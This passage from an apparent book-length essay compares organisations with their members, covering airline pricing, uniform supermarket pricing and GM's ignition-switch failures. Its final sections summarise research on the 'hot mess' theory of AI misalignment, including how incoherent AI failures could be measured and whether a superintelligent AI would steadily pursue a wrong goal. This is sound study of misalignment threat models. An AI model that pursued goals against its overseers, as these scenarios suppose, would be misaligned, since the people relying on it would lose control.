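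Hortaçsu and colleagues call this a *kludge*, the economist Jeffrey Ely's term for a fix that compensates for a bad design without removing it. The kludge creates a new problem, because the official forecast no longer matches what the analysts believe. Another department that relied on the forecast would expect too many passengers.

Cyert and March described departments that manipulate information, but the airline's analysts manipulate it for the company's benefit. Hortaçsu and colleagues saw nothing in the performance measures to suggest that the departments' incentives conflicted. Better incentives alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

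### Why no department gains by changing alone

To find out whether either department could do better, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated demand from bookings and searches on 39 routes where no other airline flew nonstop. They then simulated sales with different menus and forecasts.

In one simulation, the pricing department removed every fare at which demand was inelastic according to revenue management's models. Revenue fell by 5% and the number of seats sold fell by almost a quarter, even though the change seems like an obvious improvement. The models were wrong about passengers, partly because they ignored other flights, so the department was choosing fares based on bad information. The inflated forecasts also kept pushing prices up.

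In another set of simulations, revenue management changed its forecasts while the menus stayed the same. Inflating the forecasts less reduced revenue. Inflating them more helped slightly, but forecasts had to rise by over 50% to gain less than 1% in revenue. The airline also judges analysts partly by the accuracy of their forecasts, and analysts tend to reverse such extreme forecasts quickly.

A simple example with invented profits shows how departments that want the same thing can get stuck.

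| Company's profit | Honest forecasts | Inflated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Low fares on the menu | 97 | 100 |
| No low fares on the menu | 106 | 95 |

Suppose the company starts with low fares and inflated forecasts, and earns 100. If only the pricing department changes, profit falls to 95. If only revenue management changes, it falls to 97. If both change together, it rises to 106. But a department that experiments alone will conclude that the old way was better. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued in the 1990s that changing one part of an organisation often gains little when its parts depend on each other.

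Nobody knows whether the real airline could reach a better combination of menus and forecasts, because there are too many combinations to compare. The simulations covered only one change to the menus and one way of adjusting the forecasts, so they don't rule out that either department could gain alone.

An early seminar abstract for *Organizational Structure and Pricing* concluded that the teams did not allow optimally for each other's biases, but the 2023 draft presents the teams' decisions as sensible responses to one another. According to both versions, fixing one team's biases alone achieves little.

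### What better pricing would be worth

Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated an airline that is a unitary actor. It uses their demand estimates, sets the prices of its competing flights together and takes into account that it can change them the next day. They could run the calculation only for routes with at most two flights a day. The table shows the results alongside those of the pricing department's failed improvement, with current practice on the same routes set to 100. A traveller's surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

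| | Revenue | Seats sold | Leisure travellers' surplus | Business travellers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pricing department removes low fares | 95.1 | 76.5 | 59.8 | 98.7 | 95.1 |
| Unitary actor | 114.3 | 97.8 | 108.1 | 76.7 | 94.3 |

The unitary actor would earn 14% more revenue, but total welfare, which counts passengers as well as the airline, would be 6% lower. Both percentages come from the 2023 draft. The abstract of the 2024 published version confirms that welfare would be lower but gives no figures.

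Business travellers benefit from the airline's errors. The inflated forecasts make early fares too high, so leisure travellers, who tend to book early, would gain 8% from better pricing. Better pricing would also raise late fares, and business travellers would lose 23% of their surplus. In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (2022), Kevin Williams, one of the researchers, compared fares that change over time with a single fixed fare. The changing fares also helped leisure travellers at the expense of business travellers, but they raised welfare overall.

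The 14% is probably more than any real airline could gain. The simulated airline sets its prices with the same demand model that generates its simulated customers, so it never misjudges how sensitive they are to price. It also faces no rival that responds to its prices. The figure covers only ticket revenue, and a passenger on a cheap fare may also pay to check a bag or fly with the airline again.

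The airline may also have reasons to charge less than it could. In Walsh (2023), *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, Olivia Natan speculates that airlines may want to build loyalty or avoid attention from regulators. She adds that "in practice our solution could not be implemented". Airlines use EMSR-b because it is fast enough to price hundreds of thousands of flights a day, so they lose part of the revenue because they need a fast method.

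Treating the airline as a single actor can also mislead economists about its passengers. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated an average price elasticity of demand close to −4 when they assumed the airline's prices were optimal, and close to −1 when they did not. An optimal seller would charge more to passengers who react so little to price, so economists who assume the fares are optimal wrongly infer that passengers react strongly.

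### Supermarkets with one price everywhere

A supermarket chain's problem looks easier, because it can charge more where shoppers are less sensitive to price. In *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017) found that most chains instead charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even when the stores have very different customers and numbers of competitors. They used sales records from 2006 to 2014 for 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains.

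Within a chain, prices were only 0.47% higher in stores whose customers earned $10,000 a year more. Between chains, prices were 4.2% higher for the same difference in average income. Chains therefore seem to consider their customers' income when they set a general price level, but not when they price individual stores.

Even the 0.47% may partly reflect how the prices were recorded. The data came from the market research company Nielsen, which recorded the average price customers paid between Sunday and Saturday. One large grocer in the data changes its prices on Wednesdays, so a recorded week can mix regular and sale prices. Shoppers in poorer areas tend to buy more at the sale price, which lowers the average there even if every store posts the same prices. In the grocer's own records, which don't have this problem, regular prices showed almost no relation to income.

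DellaVigna and Gentzkow also examined 114 stores that had moved from one chain to another through takeovers. Each store's prices had closely followed the old chain's, then switched sharply to following the new chain's, although its customers stayed much the same.

They used a standard formula to estimate what uniform pricing costs. A store's most profitable price is the cost of supplying one more item multiplied by η/(1 + η), where η is the store's price elasticity, assumed to be constant and below −1. In a typical chain, a store whose customers were fairly insensitive to price had an elasticity of −2.22 and should charge 1.82 times cost. A store whose customers were fairly sensitive had an elasticity of −2.81 and should charge 1.55 times cost. The first store's prices should therefore be about 17% higher, but the actual difference was only 0.4% on average.

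By this calculation, the median food chain could earn another $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by setting the best price in each store. That is a lot of money for a business with thin margins, but the loss is small compared with the pricing errors, because profit changes slowly near its maximum. Suppose the two stores each buy an item for $1 and sell it for $1.67. That price is about 8% too low in one store and about 8% too high in the other, yet each store loses only about 1% of its gross profit on the item, which managers could easily miss.

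DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that uniform pricing raises prices by about 3.4% for shoppers at stores in the poorest tenth of areas and lowers them by about 6.5% in the richest tenth. Here too, bad pricing benefits the customers who would pay more.

### Why managers keep uniform prices

The two explanations that managers, consultants and industry analysts most often gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow were inertia and the chain's image. A consultant said that when computers made sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, chains had to choose whether to improve their price levels and sales or to vary prices between stores, and they chose the former. A former executive at a large national retailer said a manager would likely respond to a new pricing method with "Your science does not solve my job," because any new method has to fit in with discount budgets and regional profit targets.

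Incentives can strengthen this inertia. A team may do most of the work to introduce flexible prices but receive few of the benefits. A manager who tries them may also take most of the blame if they fail, but share the benefit with colleagues if they succeed. Each manager then has good reason to leave prices alone, even though the company would like someone to test whether flexible prices raise profit.

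Chains may charge the same prices everywhere to protect their image, because customers would feel cheated if they discovered that another branch charges less. The British supermarket Asda told the UK's Competition Commission that giving up national pricing would be "commercial suicide". If this explanation is right, uniform pricing isn't a mistake. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that image is the main reason for it. Few shoppers in Akron, Ohio, know what a shop in Milwaukee charges, and Starbucks and McDonald's vary their prices without causing an outcry.

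Chains with more nearby competitors did not have more uniform prices, so avoiding price wars is probably not why chains keep prices uniform. Chains that stood to gain more from varying their prices varied them more. This suggests that changing the pricing system has a fixed cost, which only large gains can justify. The cost might be new software or the effort of overcoming colleagues' resistance.

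### Whether chains could know the right prices

Perhaps chains charge the same prices across stores because they cannot tell how customers differ from store to store. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, tried to reproduce the analysis that a sophisticated retailer could do with its own data. For the median brand, they could distinguish only 7.5% of a chain's store elasticities from the chain's average in the same local market at 95% confidence, and only 21.2% at 80% confidence. They concluded that chains probably vary their prices so little because demand is similar across their stores in a local market and the differences are hard to detect.

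This is a good explanation for uniform prices within a city, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow expect most of the gains to come from charging different prices in different places. A chain also doesn't need a separate elasticity for every product in every store. It could raise or lower all of a store's prices by the same percentage, based on local income, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow think even this crude scheme would bring large gains. The chain doesn't need 95% confidence in its estimates either, because acting on uncertain estimates can still be profitable if they are right on average.

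A more serious objection is that the elasticities may be wrong. For *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) worked with a Midwestern grocer that let a pricing company set prices at random. Over 35 weeks, 82 stores used 389,890 random prices for 409 products, while 34 others set prices as usual.

The random prices gave an average elasticity of −0.34, and the usual prices gave about −2.0. This is probably because shops often lower prices when customers are about to buy more anyway, such as before a holiday, so ordinary sales records make the price cut look more effective than it was. DellaVigna and Gentzkow had tried to avoid this by using the chain's prices in other cities, which local demand should not affect. Bray and colleagues tried the same method, but it did not close the gap.

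At an elasticity of −0.34, the pricing formula gives a meaningless negative price. If customers always reacted so little, a shop could keep earning more by raising prices. There must be a limit, because customers would eventually shop elsewhere. Bray and colleagues found similar results when they gave customers three months to react, but changing some products' prices for part of a year may not show what happens when a shop becomes known as expensive.

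The experiment makes the $16.1 million figure unreliable, but it doesn't show that the chains price well. They may be charging too little everywhere, which could cost them far more than uniform pricing does. They may also be right to protect a reputation for low prices.

### Whether an employee could do better

Both studies compare companies with a calculated optimum. As with Yudkowsky's test of efficiency, a company can fall short of this standard and still do better than any of its members. No employee could set an airline's prices alone, so on that task the airline is far above its best-member baseline, even if it earns less than it could.

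An employee might still know better than the company on part of the task. A revenue management analyst can see that some fares on the menu are too low by her own models, and she would probably advise the pricing department to remove them. But in the simulation, following this advice cut revenue by 5%, so the airline did better with its combination of low fares and inflated forecasts. Somebody who understood all the departments and the program might have a better plan, but nobody has tested one.

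The supermarkets are a stronger example than the airline of a company that may do worse than one of its members would, because one manager with census data and a spreadsheet could propose higher prices in richer areas. The former executive told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that uniform pricing was probably "a missed opportunity", which is the closest either study comes to showing that a member saw what the company missed. But the executive added that it might be one of the smaller ones, so a chain's best strategist might also leave the prices alone and work on something more valuable.

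An experiment could settle the question for a particular company. Each pricing manager and analyst would write a complete plan for a sample of routes or stores, using the company's data and software. The company would assign some routes or stores at random to each person's plan, leave others under its usual process and compare the profits. It would use the first half of the results to identify the best employee and only the second half to compare that person with the company, since otherwise it might pick someone who had been lucky. If the chosen employee's plan earned more than the usual process in the second half, the company would have fallen below its best-member baseline.

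An airline has enough flights for such a test. Suppose revenue per flight has a standard deviation of 40% of its average, and flights don't affect each other. Comparing about 6,300 flights under each plan would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference in revenue at the usual 5% significance level. In practice the test would need more flights, because passengers switch between them. The airline should also assign whole routes to each plan, so that flights under one plan don't gain revenue by drawing passengers from flights under another.

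Persuading an airline to take part would be harder. According to *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022), airlines may avoid randomised pricing for fear of losing revenue. But the grocer accepted hundreds of thousands of random prices, and *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) reports a several-month trial in which an airline used an algorithm to price extras sold with its tickets. A similar trial could test an employee's prices instead.

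## General Motors and the ignition switch: what a company knows about itself

The airline's analysts knew about the low fares and worked around them. At General Motors (GM), the American car maker, different employees each knew some of the facts that explained why airbags failed in some of its small cars, but the company took more than a decade to recall the cars.

A car's ignition switch has Off, Accessory and Run positions, and a spring-loaded plunger holds the key in Run while the car is moving. In several GM models the plunger was too weak, so a heavy key ring or the driver's knee could turn the key to Accessory. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbag control unit shut down.

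GM's specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of Run. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the axis, so a 5-newton push (about the weight of half a kilogram) applied 3 cm from the axis would just be enough. The switches in these cars turned more easily. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from working. DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) put the number of deaths linked to the defect at 124.

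GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents for his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (2014). In 2015 GM also admitted to a detailed statement of facts in an agreement with the US Justice Department, under which it forfeited $900 million and prosecutors put criminal charges on hold.

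### From a weak switch to a recall

The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch fell short of the specification. The GM engineer in charge of it, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on. GM began selling cars with the switch in 2002, in the Saturn Ion, and put it in the Chevrolet Cobalt two years later. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to the Senate, reports that one engineer approved the switch alone and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not learn this until 2013.

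Drivers soon reported engines cutting out on the road. GM engineers opened an inquiry in November 2004 and closed it the following March without changing anything. They regarded the stalls as a nuisance to customers, not a danger, so any repair had to be worth its cost. Valukas found that a presentation to one committee on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM also rejected a new key head with a small hole for the key ring instead of a slot, which would have stopped the ring from sliding to one side and pulling on the key with more leverage. The new key head would have cost less than a dollar a car.

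In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. For cars already on the road, GM only offered a plastic key insert to customers who complained. About 430 customers received one in nine years.

GM staff began tracking airbag failures in Cobalts in 2007, and engineers traced them to the switch in spring 2012. The company announced a recall on 7 February 2014 and later extended it to 2.6 million cars.

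### Who knew what

The Justice Department's statement of facts shows how early the company's employees had the relevant information.

| Fact | Who knew it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the key out of Run disables the airbags | Some GM employees | 2001 |
| The switch is below specification | The switch engineer and the supplier | 2002 |
| A driver's knee can turn the key | Engineers and two safety executives | 2005 |
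| New cars have a stronger switch | The switch engineer and some colleagues | 2006–07 |
| A Cobalt's power was recorded as off in a crash where the airbags failed | An airbag engineer, a company lawyer and a safety investigator | 2009 |

The first and third facts are enough to predict the deaths. If a knee can turn the key, and turning the key disables the airbags, a knee can disable the airbags. By 2005 the company had both facts, but the engineers investigating the stalls did not know the first. The laboratory groups similarly never discussed their unshared facts, but they at least knew which question they had to answer.

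Once GM's engineers had classified the stalls as a matter of customer satisfaction, they compared the price of repairs and had little reason to ask what else stopped working when the engine did. One manager in the first inquiry, who was responsible for the Cobalt's performance, thought the loss of power steering and brakes made the switch a safety problem and wanted it repaired whatever the cost. His colleagues overruled him. He hadn't thought of the airbags, but he was right that the switch was a safety problem, so the company did worse on this decision than one of its own members.

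GM also contradicted itself. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. The weak ignition switch cut off other systems as well as power steering, but GM did not classify it as a safety defect for almost four more years.

One of GM's committees should have made the connection. It brought together engineers responsible for different parts of the car so that somebody would notice when a fault in one system affected another. But Valukas found it hard to establish who had sat on GM's committees or what they had considered, because they rarely kept minutes. "No single person owned any decision," he wrote (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2014). A witness described to him the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at someone else. GM Authority (2014) reports that Valukas saw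 the same habit throughout the Cobalt investigation.

The evidence about crashes went mainly to the lawyers who handled claims. They and the airbag engineer who advised them saw many cases in which the airbags had failed, but the engineers who had studied the stalls worked elsewhere. The lawyer responsible for airbag claims became worried that the safety investigators were neglecting the problem. In July 2011 the legal department took the unusual step of calling the investigators to a meeting, where the airbag engineer showed photographs of three crashes. *ACC Docket*, a magazine for company lawyers, says the report criticised the legal department for, among other things, failing to spot such patterns, but it questions whether the criticisms are fair. Many of these lawyers were employed to settle individual claims, while the investigators were responsible for finding defects.

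The unchanged part number misled investigators looking for the cause. Cars built after about the end of 2006 seemed to be free of the problem, but the records indicated that they had the same switch as earlier cars, so the investigators thought the switch could not explain the difference. When they asked the switch engineer in early 2012 whether he had changed anything relevant, he said no. Yet an engineer working on another matter had noted the change in GM's records in March 2007.

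### What a state trooper worked out

In October 2006 a Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and hit a telephone box and two trees. Its airbags did not inflate, and two teenage passengers died. Keith Young, a state trooper who specialised in reconstructing accidents, found from both the car's data recorder and the key that the ignition switch was in the Accessory position.

According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Young then found five complaints to the federal safety regulator about Cobalts that had stalled on the road. Three of the drivers said their legs had touched the key or ignition. Young also found GM's own bulletin to dealers about the switch. He concluded that the key had slipped out of Run before the crash, disabling the airbags.

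Young finished his report on 14 February 2007. That April, an Indiana University team investigating the same crash for the regulator suggested the same explanation and, like Young, cited GM's bulletin. GM's legal department saved Young's report in its files on 2 March 2007, but only one legal assistant opened it there before 2014, according to NBC News' *'On Deaf Ears'*.

One man therefore took about four months to find an explanation that GM's engineers reached five years later. This comparison is a little unfair to the engineers, because he had only one wreck to explain and it happened to be informative: the Saturn Ion's data recorder stopped recording when the power failed. Other explanations were also possible. GM's investigators suspected that an electrical fault had made the recorders show the wrong switch position, and in 2009 the recorders' supplier gave a switched-off ignition as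 one of two possible reasons for another airbag failure.

But Young's report should have led somebody to test the switch, which was easy to do. In spring 2012 a group of GM engineers visited a scrapyard to look for electrical faults, and one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a fishing shop for a scale, measured the force needed to turn the key and found it unusually low. One of the engineers then looked up the old complaints and the bulletin, and reported the probable cause to his boss the next day.

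The regulator missed the connection too, although it had Young's report and had commissioned the Indiana study. A congressional staff report, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2014), found that the agency had enough information to identify a possible defect in 2007 but never explored the link.

### Self-knowledge without consciousness

Collective self-knowledge is an organisation's access to its own states, much as a person can say what she believes or remembers and act on it. We can test it by asking the organisation about itself and seeing whether it gives the right answer in time to be useful.

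GM failed two such tests. In its first notice to dealers, in February 2005, it described the fault as a stall, but it left that word out of the later bulletin. A mechanic who searched for "stall" after a customer complained would not have found the bulletin. Then, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Georgia, the family's lawyer asked whether GM had changed the switch. GM denied any change that would affect how easily the key turned, although there was one in its own records. The family's side showed that the switch had changed by comparing an old one with a newer one and finding that the plungers had different lengths.

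More records alone would not have solved this problem. Valukas's team found the relevant papers because it had a specific question, a large staff and access to everything, none of which an ordinary GM engineer had.

Access of this kind does not require consciousness, and a conscious company could still lose a trooper's report. Philosophers disagree about whether groups could be conscious at all. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that a country has the features that lead materialists to call animals conscious. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it monitors itself and responds to its surroundings. Christian List, who helped prove the impossibility theorem about group judgments, tentatively took the other side in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018). He accepts that companies and states can be agents,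 but he relies on a theory that ties consciousness to how tightly a system's parts are integrated. People in a company are much more loosely connected than the parts of a brain.

### When the law adds employees' knowledge together

Courts have to decide what a company knew because many offences require knowledge. In the United States, a company is normally responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule does not cover cases in which no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

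A federal appeals court filled the gap in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so if one knew part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape their duties by doing so. This became known as the *collective knowledge doctrine*.

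One objection to the doctrine is that a company can have all the relevant facts without knowing what they imply together. The doctrine implies that GM knew by 2005 that a driver's knee could disable the airbags, even if nobody had thought of this. A large company would "know" countless things in this sense, including many that it could not have worked out through any reasonable search.

Another objection is that adding up what innocent employees know cannot produce an intention to break the law. The bank's offence had to be wilful, so the court looked for separate evidence of wilfulness, such as indifference to the reporting rules. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the case was really about a bank that had avoided finding out. In 2010, another appeals court refused to use collective knowledge to prove that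 a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

A different legal standard covers what a company should have known. It came up because GM went bankrupt in June 2009 and sold its business to a new company, free of most claims against the old one. The Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016) dealt with drivers who said nobody had warned them that they were about to lose their claims. According to Heilman's summary in *Elliott, et al. v. General Motors LLC*, the court held that the old company owed notice to the owners of cars with defects it "knew or should have known" about. Law360 (2016) reports that at least 24 employees had known of the switch defect, though people who knew the switch was faulty did not always know about the airbags.

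This standard seems better suited to a case like GM's, because it holds a company responsible for failing to make a reasonable search without treating scattered facts as a belief.

### Whether employees knew and kept silent

GM announced in a press release, *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014), that the report had revealed "no conspiracy or cover-up". Fifteen employees had left the company. Critics thought this conclusion suited GM too well. Valukas was chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM (Insurance Journal, 2014).

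The consumer group Center for Auto Safety dismissed the report as "an elaborate whitewash". Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) complains that Valukas largely ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to the regulator. That figure covers all claims about the recalled models, so it doesn't show how many people the switch harmed. The group's stronger point is that a federal court ruled against GM in 1976 in a case about cars that stalled on the road, and called stalling an obvious safety hazard. The engineers who treated stalls as an inconvenience in 2005 either didn't know about the ruling or ignored it.

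Some of the silence was deliberate. GM later admitted to the Justice Department that the manager had removed "stall" from the bulletin to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. From spring 2012, lawyers and senior safety staff knew that the switch could disable airbags. The law required the company to report a known safety defect within five working days, but GM took about 20 months. Staff kept the matter out of the normal recall process while they worked out the repair, the supply of parts and what to say in public. During that time, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the weak switch and a GM safety certificate, and another driver died.

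For those 20 months, the failure was mainly one of incentives. The company again did worse than one of its members, because the engineer who had measured the switch in the scrapyard knew the answer and had told his superiors. A slow process only partly explains the delay. At a meeting in November 2013, GM told the regulator that it took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a case had formally entered the process. The switch case had entered two days before that meeting, and the decision took 87 days.

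Incentives explain the earlier years less well. The lawyer who called the 2011 meeting wanted an answer and did not get one, and the investigators could not understand why older and newer cars differed. The regulator had no commercial motive to ignore the problem, yet it overlooked the same report. Nobody has shown that anyone at GM connected the weak switch to the airbags before 2012 and kept quiet about it.

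The two kinds of failure also made each other worse. An employee who avoids a word because it might alarm the regulator also hides the problem from colleagues who later search for that word. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader argued in Time that few GM employees would have risked their careers by reporting a problem to their superiors.

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that the company had added 35 safety investigators, appointed a senior lawyer to help share information and started a programme called Speak Up For Safety (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). The programme might have helped the manager whose colleagues overruled him in 2005, but it would have done little for whoever noted the new switch in March 2007, because that person had no reason to think anybody needed to know about it.

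## A survey that ranked institutions by intelligence and coherence

Large organisations may contradict themselves, as GM did over power steering, because they do so many things at once. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed more generally that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherently it tends to behave, whether it is an animal, a person, an institution or an AI model.

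He was responding to the argument that a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal. He thought this argument assumes without evidence that such an AI would be far more coherent than people. Coherence has no standard measure, so he asked scientists he knew for their opinions.

### How the volunteers ranked 60 entities

Fourteen people took part. All of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each drew up a list: one of machine learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of institutions such as companies, governments and charities. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence.)

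The first group judged how intelligent each entity was, with the instruction "This question is about capability. It is explicitly not about competence." They were to ignore, as far as possible, how well the entity used its intelligence. The second group answered one question in three wordings: how well the entity's behaviour can be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function" (one unchanging scale that scores every outcome), how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

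The first question leaves out competence, so it is closer to Steiner's potential productivity than to the actual performance at issue in the airline and GM cases. A company that employs a thousand experts and wastes most of their work could still rank near the top.

Sohl-Dickstein took some care to avoid influencing the answers. He didn't tell the volunteers his theory, he shuffled the list for each of them, and he had no one rank both qualities, so they couldn't adjust one ranking to fit the other. But the group was small and its members had similar training, and he describes the survey as a pilot.

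### Smarter institutions ranked as less coherent

Among living creatures, among machine learning models and among institutions, the entities that one group of volunteers judged smarter were the ones that the other group judged less coherent. The relationship differed between categories, however. For example, at the same level of judged intelligence, the volunteers considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures.

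The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence, even when comparing very different things, but their rankings of coherence differed widely. If they disagreed only because they were guessing, this would weaken the measured link between the two qualities, not create it. It would be more worrying if they understood the question differently, because the average ranking would then mix several properties.

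At least one volunteer in the survey ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual, reasoning that organisations are made of people and not knowing how else to compare the two. This assumes that a group is at least as intelligent as its members, which is the point in dispute, so the survey doesn't directly settle it. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that the assumption holds in general, and quotes Terry Pratchett's joke that a mob's IQ is that of its stupidest member divided by the number of people in the mob. He also considers the opposite possibility, that an organisation's internal rules let it direct many people towards a goal more coherently than any of them could manage alone.

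### Capability multiplied by coherence

An organisation can be less coherent than another and still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an agent applies to its goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently.

Suppose a firm has ten employees and 90% of their work serves its goal, so it gets the useful work of nine people. The firm grows to 1,000 employees, but departments now duplicate each other's projects and hold unnecessary meetings, and only 30% of the work serves the goal. The firm is much less coherent, yet it gets the useful work of 300 people, 33 times as much. It would achieve less than the small firm only if the share of work that serves the goal fell below 0.9%. Each employee contributes a third as much as before, so the firm wastes more of its members' abilities even though it achieves more in total. Ringelmann's rope-pulling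 groups showed the same pattern.

The formula counts incoherent work as useless, but some of it does damage. If 300 of the 1,000 employees serve the goal, 450 do nothing for it and 250 undo their colleagues' work, the firm gets the work of 50 people, not 300. If the number undoing their colleagues' work rose to 300, the firm would achieve nothing.

Whether growing smarter makes institutions more effective therefore depends on how fast coherence falls as capability rises. If doubling capability cuts the coherent share by a fifth, the institution achieves 1.6 times as much, but if it cuts the share by more than half, the institution achieves less than before. The survey cannot distinguish these cases because it collected rankings. An institution ranked tenth for intelligence might have twice the capability of the one ranked eleventh, or only slightly more.

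Readers on LessWrong made a similar point when they discussed *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One proposed replacing "intelligence" in arguments about AI with a "general competence factor", defined as intelligence times coherence, since customers pay for the combination. Another, gwern, pointed out that the volunteers had ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet everyone in the country has to obey its laws, and that people routinely kill amoebas with bleach, however coherent the amoebas are.

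### Why capable institutions may only look incoherent

Observers may mistake a plan they don't understand for a lack of one. Sohl-Dickstein raises this problem himself, noting that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of their actions because crows are smarter. Similarly, an outsider would probably call the airline's inflated forecasts self-defeating, but they were making up for low fares.

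Simple behaviour, by contrast, can make something seem more coherent. One LessWrong reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it needs water, so it is hardly pursuing a goal in the way a thirsty rat would. But its behaviour is easy to describe, so it seems coherent. A charity that runs one soup kitchen may seem more coherent than a health ministry, even if the ministry pursues its many goals just as well.

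The wording of the question probably encouraged this. An organisation with many unrelated goals fits a single fixed utility function badly even if its departments don't interfere with each other, while one with a single goal can still be a mess if its departments do. Volunteers who focused on the first wording might therefore have ranked the same company very differently from those who focused on the last, which could explain much of their disagreement.

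An organisation can become less tidy and still get better at pursuing its goals. In the discussion below RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a criticism of later work by Sohl-Dickstein and others, one commenter agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. The commenter suggested distinguishing *relative coherence*, how well an agent organises its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, from *absolute coherence*, the ability to make many parts work together at all. A company of ten people in a garage may have high relative coherence because rearranging it would improve little, but it lacks the absolute coherence to run a search engine for the whole world.

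The choice of institutions may also have produced the result. People asked to list institutions mostly think of notable ones, and an institution can become notable by being either intelligent or coherent. Suppose that half of 100 institutions are intelligent and half are coherent, with no connection between the two, so that 25 have both qualities and 25 have neither. If nobody has heard of the 25 with neither, only the other 75 can be listed. Among those 75, half of the 50 intelligent institutions are coherent, compared with all 25 of the less intelligent ones, so intelligence would seem to go with incoherence.

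Sohl-Dickstein proposed a less subjective way to measure organisations, by the share of their staff, money or time that goes to activities not directly linked to their mission. Researchers would have to decide whether a charity's fundraising counts as such an activity. The measure would detect waste but could miss conflict between departments, since a sales department and a factory can both spend every hour on the company's business and still undo each other's work.

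### Bias and variance in AI models

AI models are easier to study because researchers can give the same model the same question many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this to measure coherence instead of relying on opinions about it. The team included Sohl-Dickstein, who was by then at the AI company Anthropic.

They split a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. For numerical answers, the average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. *Error incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. The table shows three imaginary models answering a question whose correct answer is 100.

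| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 105 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 95 or 105, equally often | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 101 or 107, equally often | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on software repairs, and on questions about safety. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used versions of the same split that work with probabilities.

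Their clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this. But the pattern also appeared when they compared different attempts at the same task. Errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent than errors in the shorter ones, though the two groups of attempts were about equally accurate.

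Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors were not consistently more or less coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they could reach it reliably.

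Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary of the work gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What averaging several runs can fix

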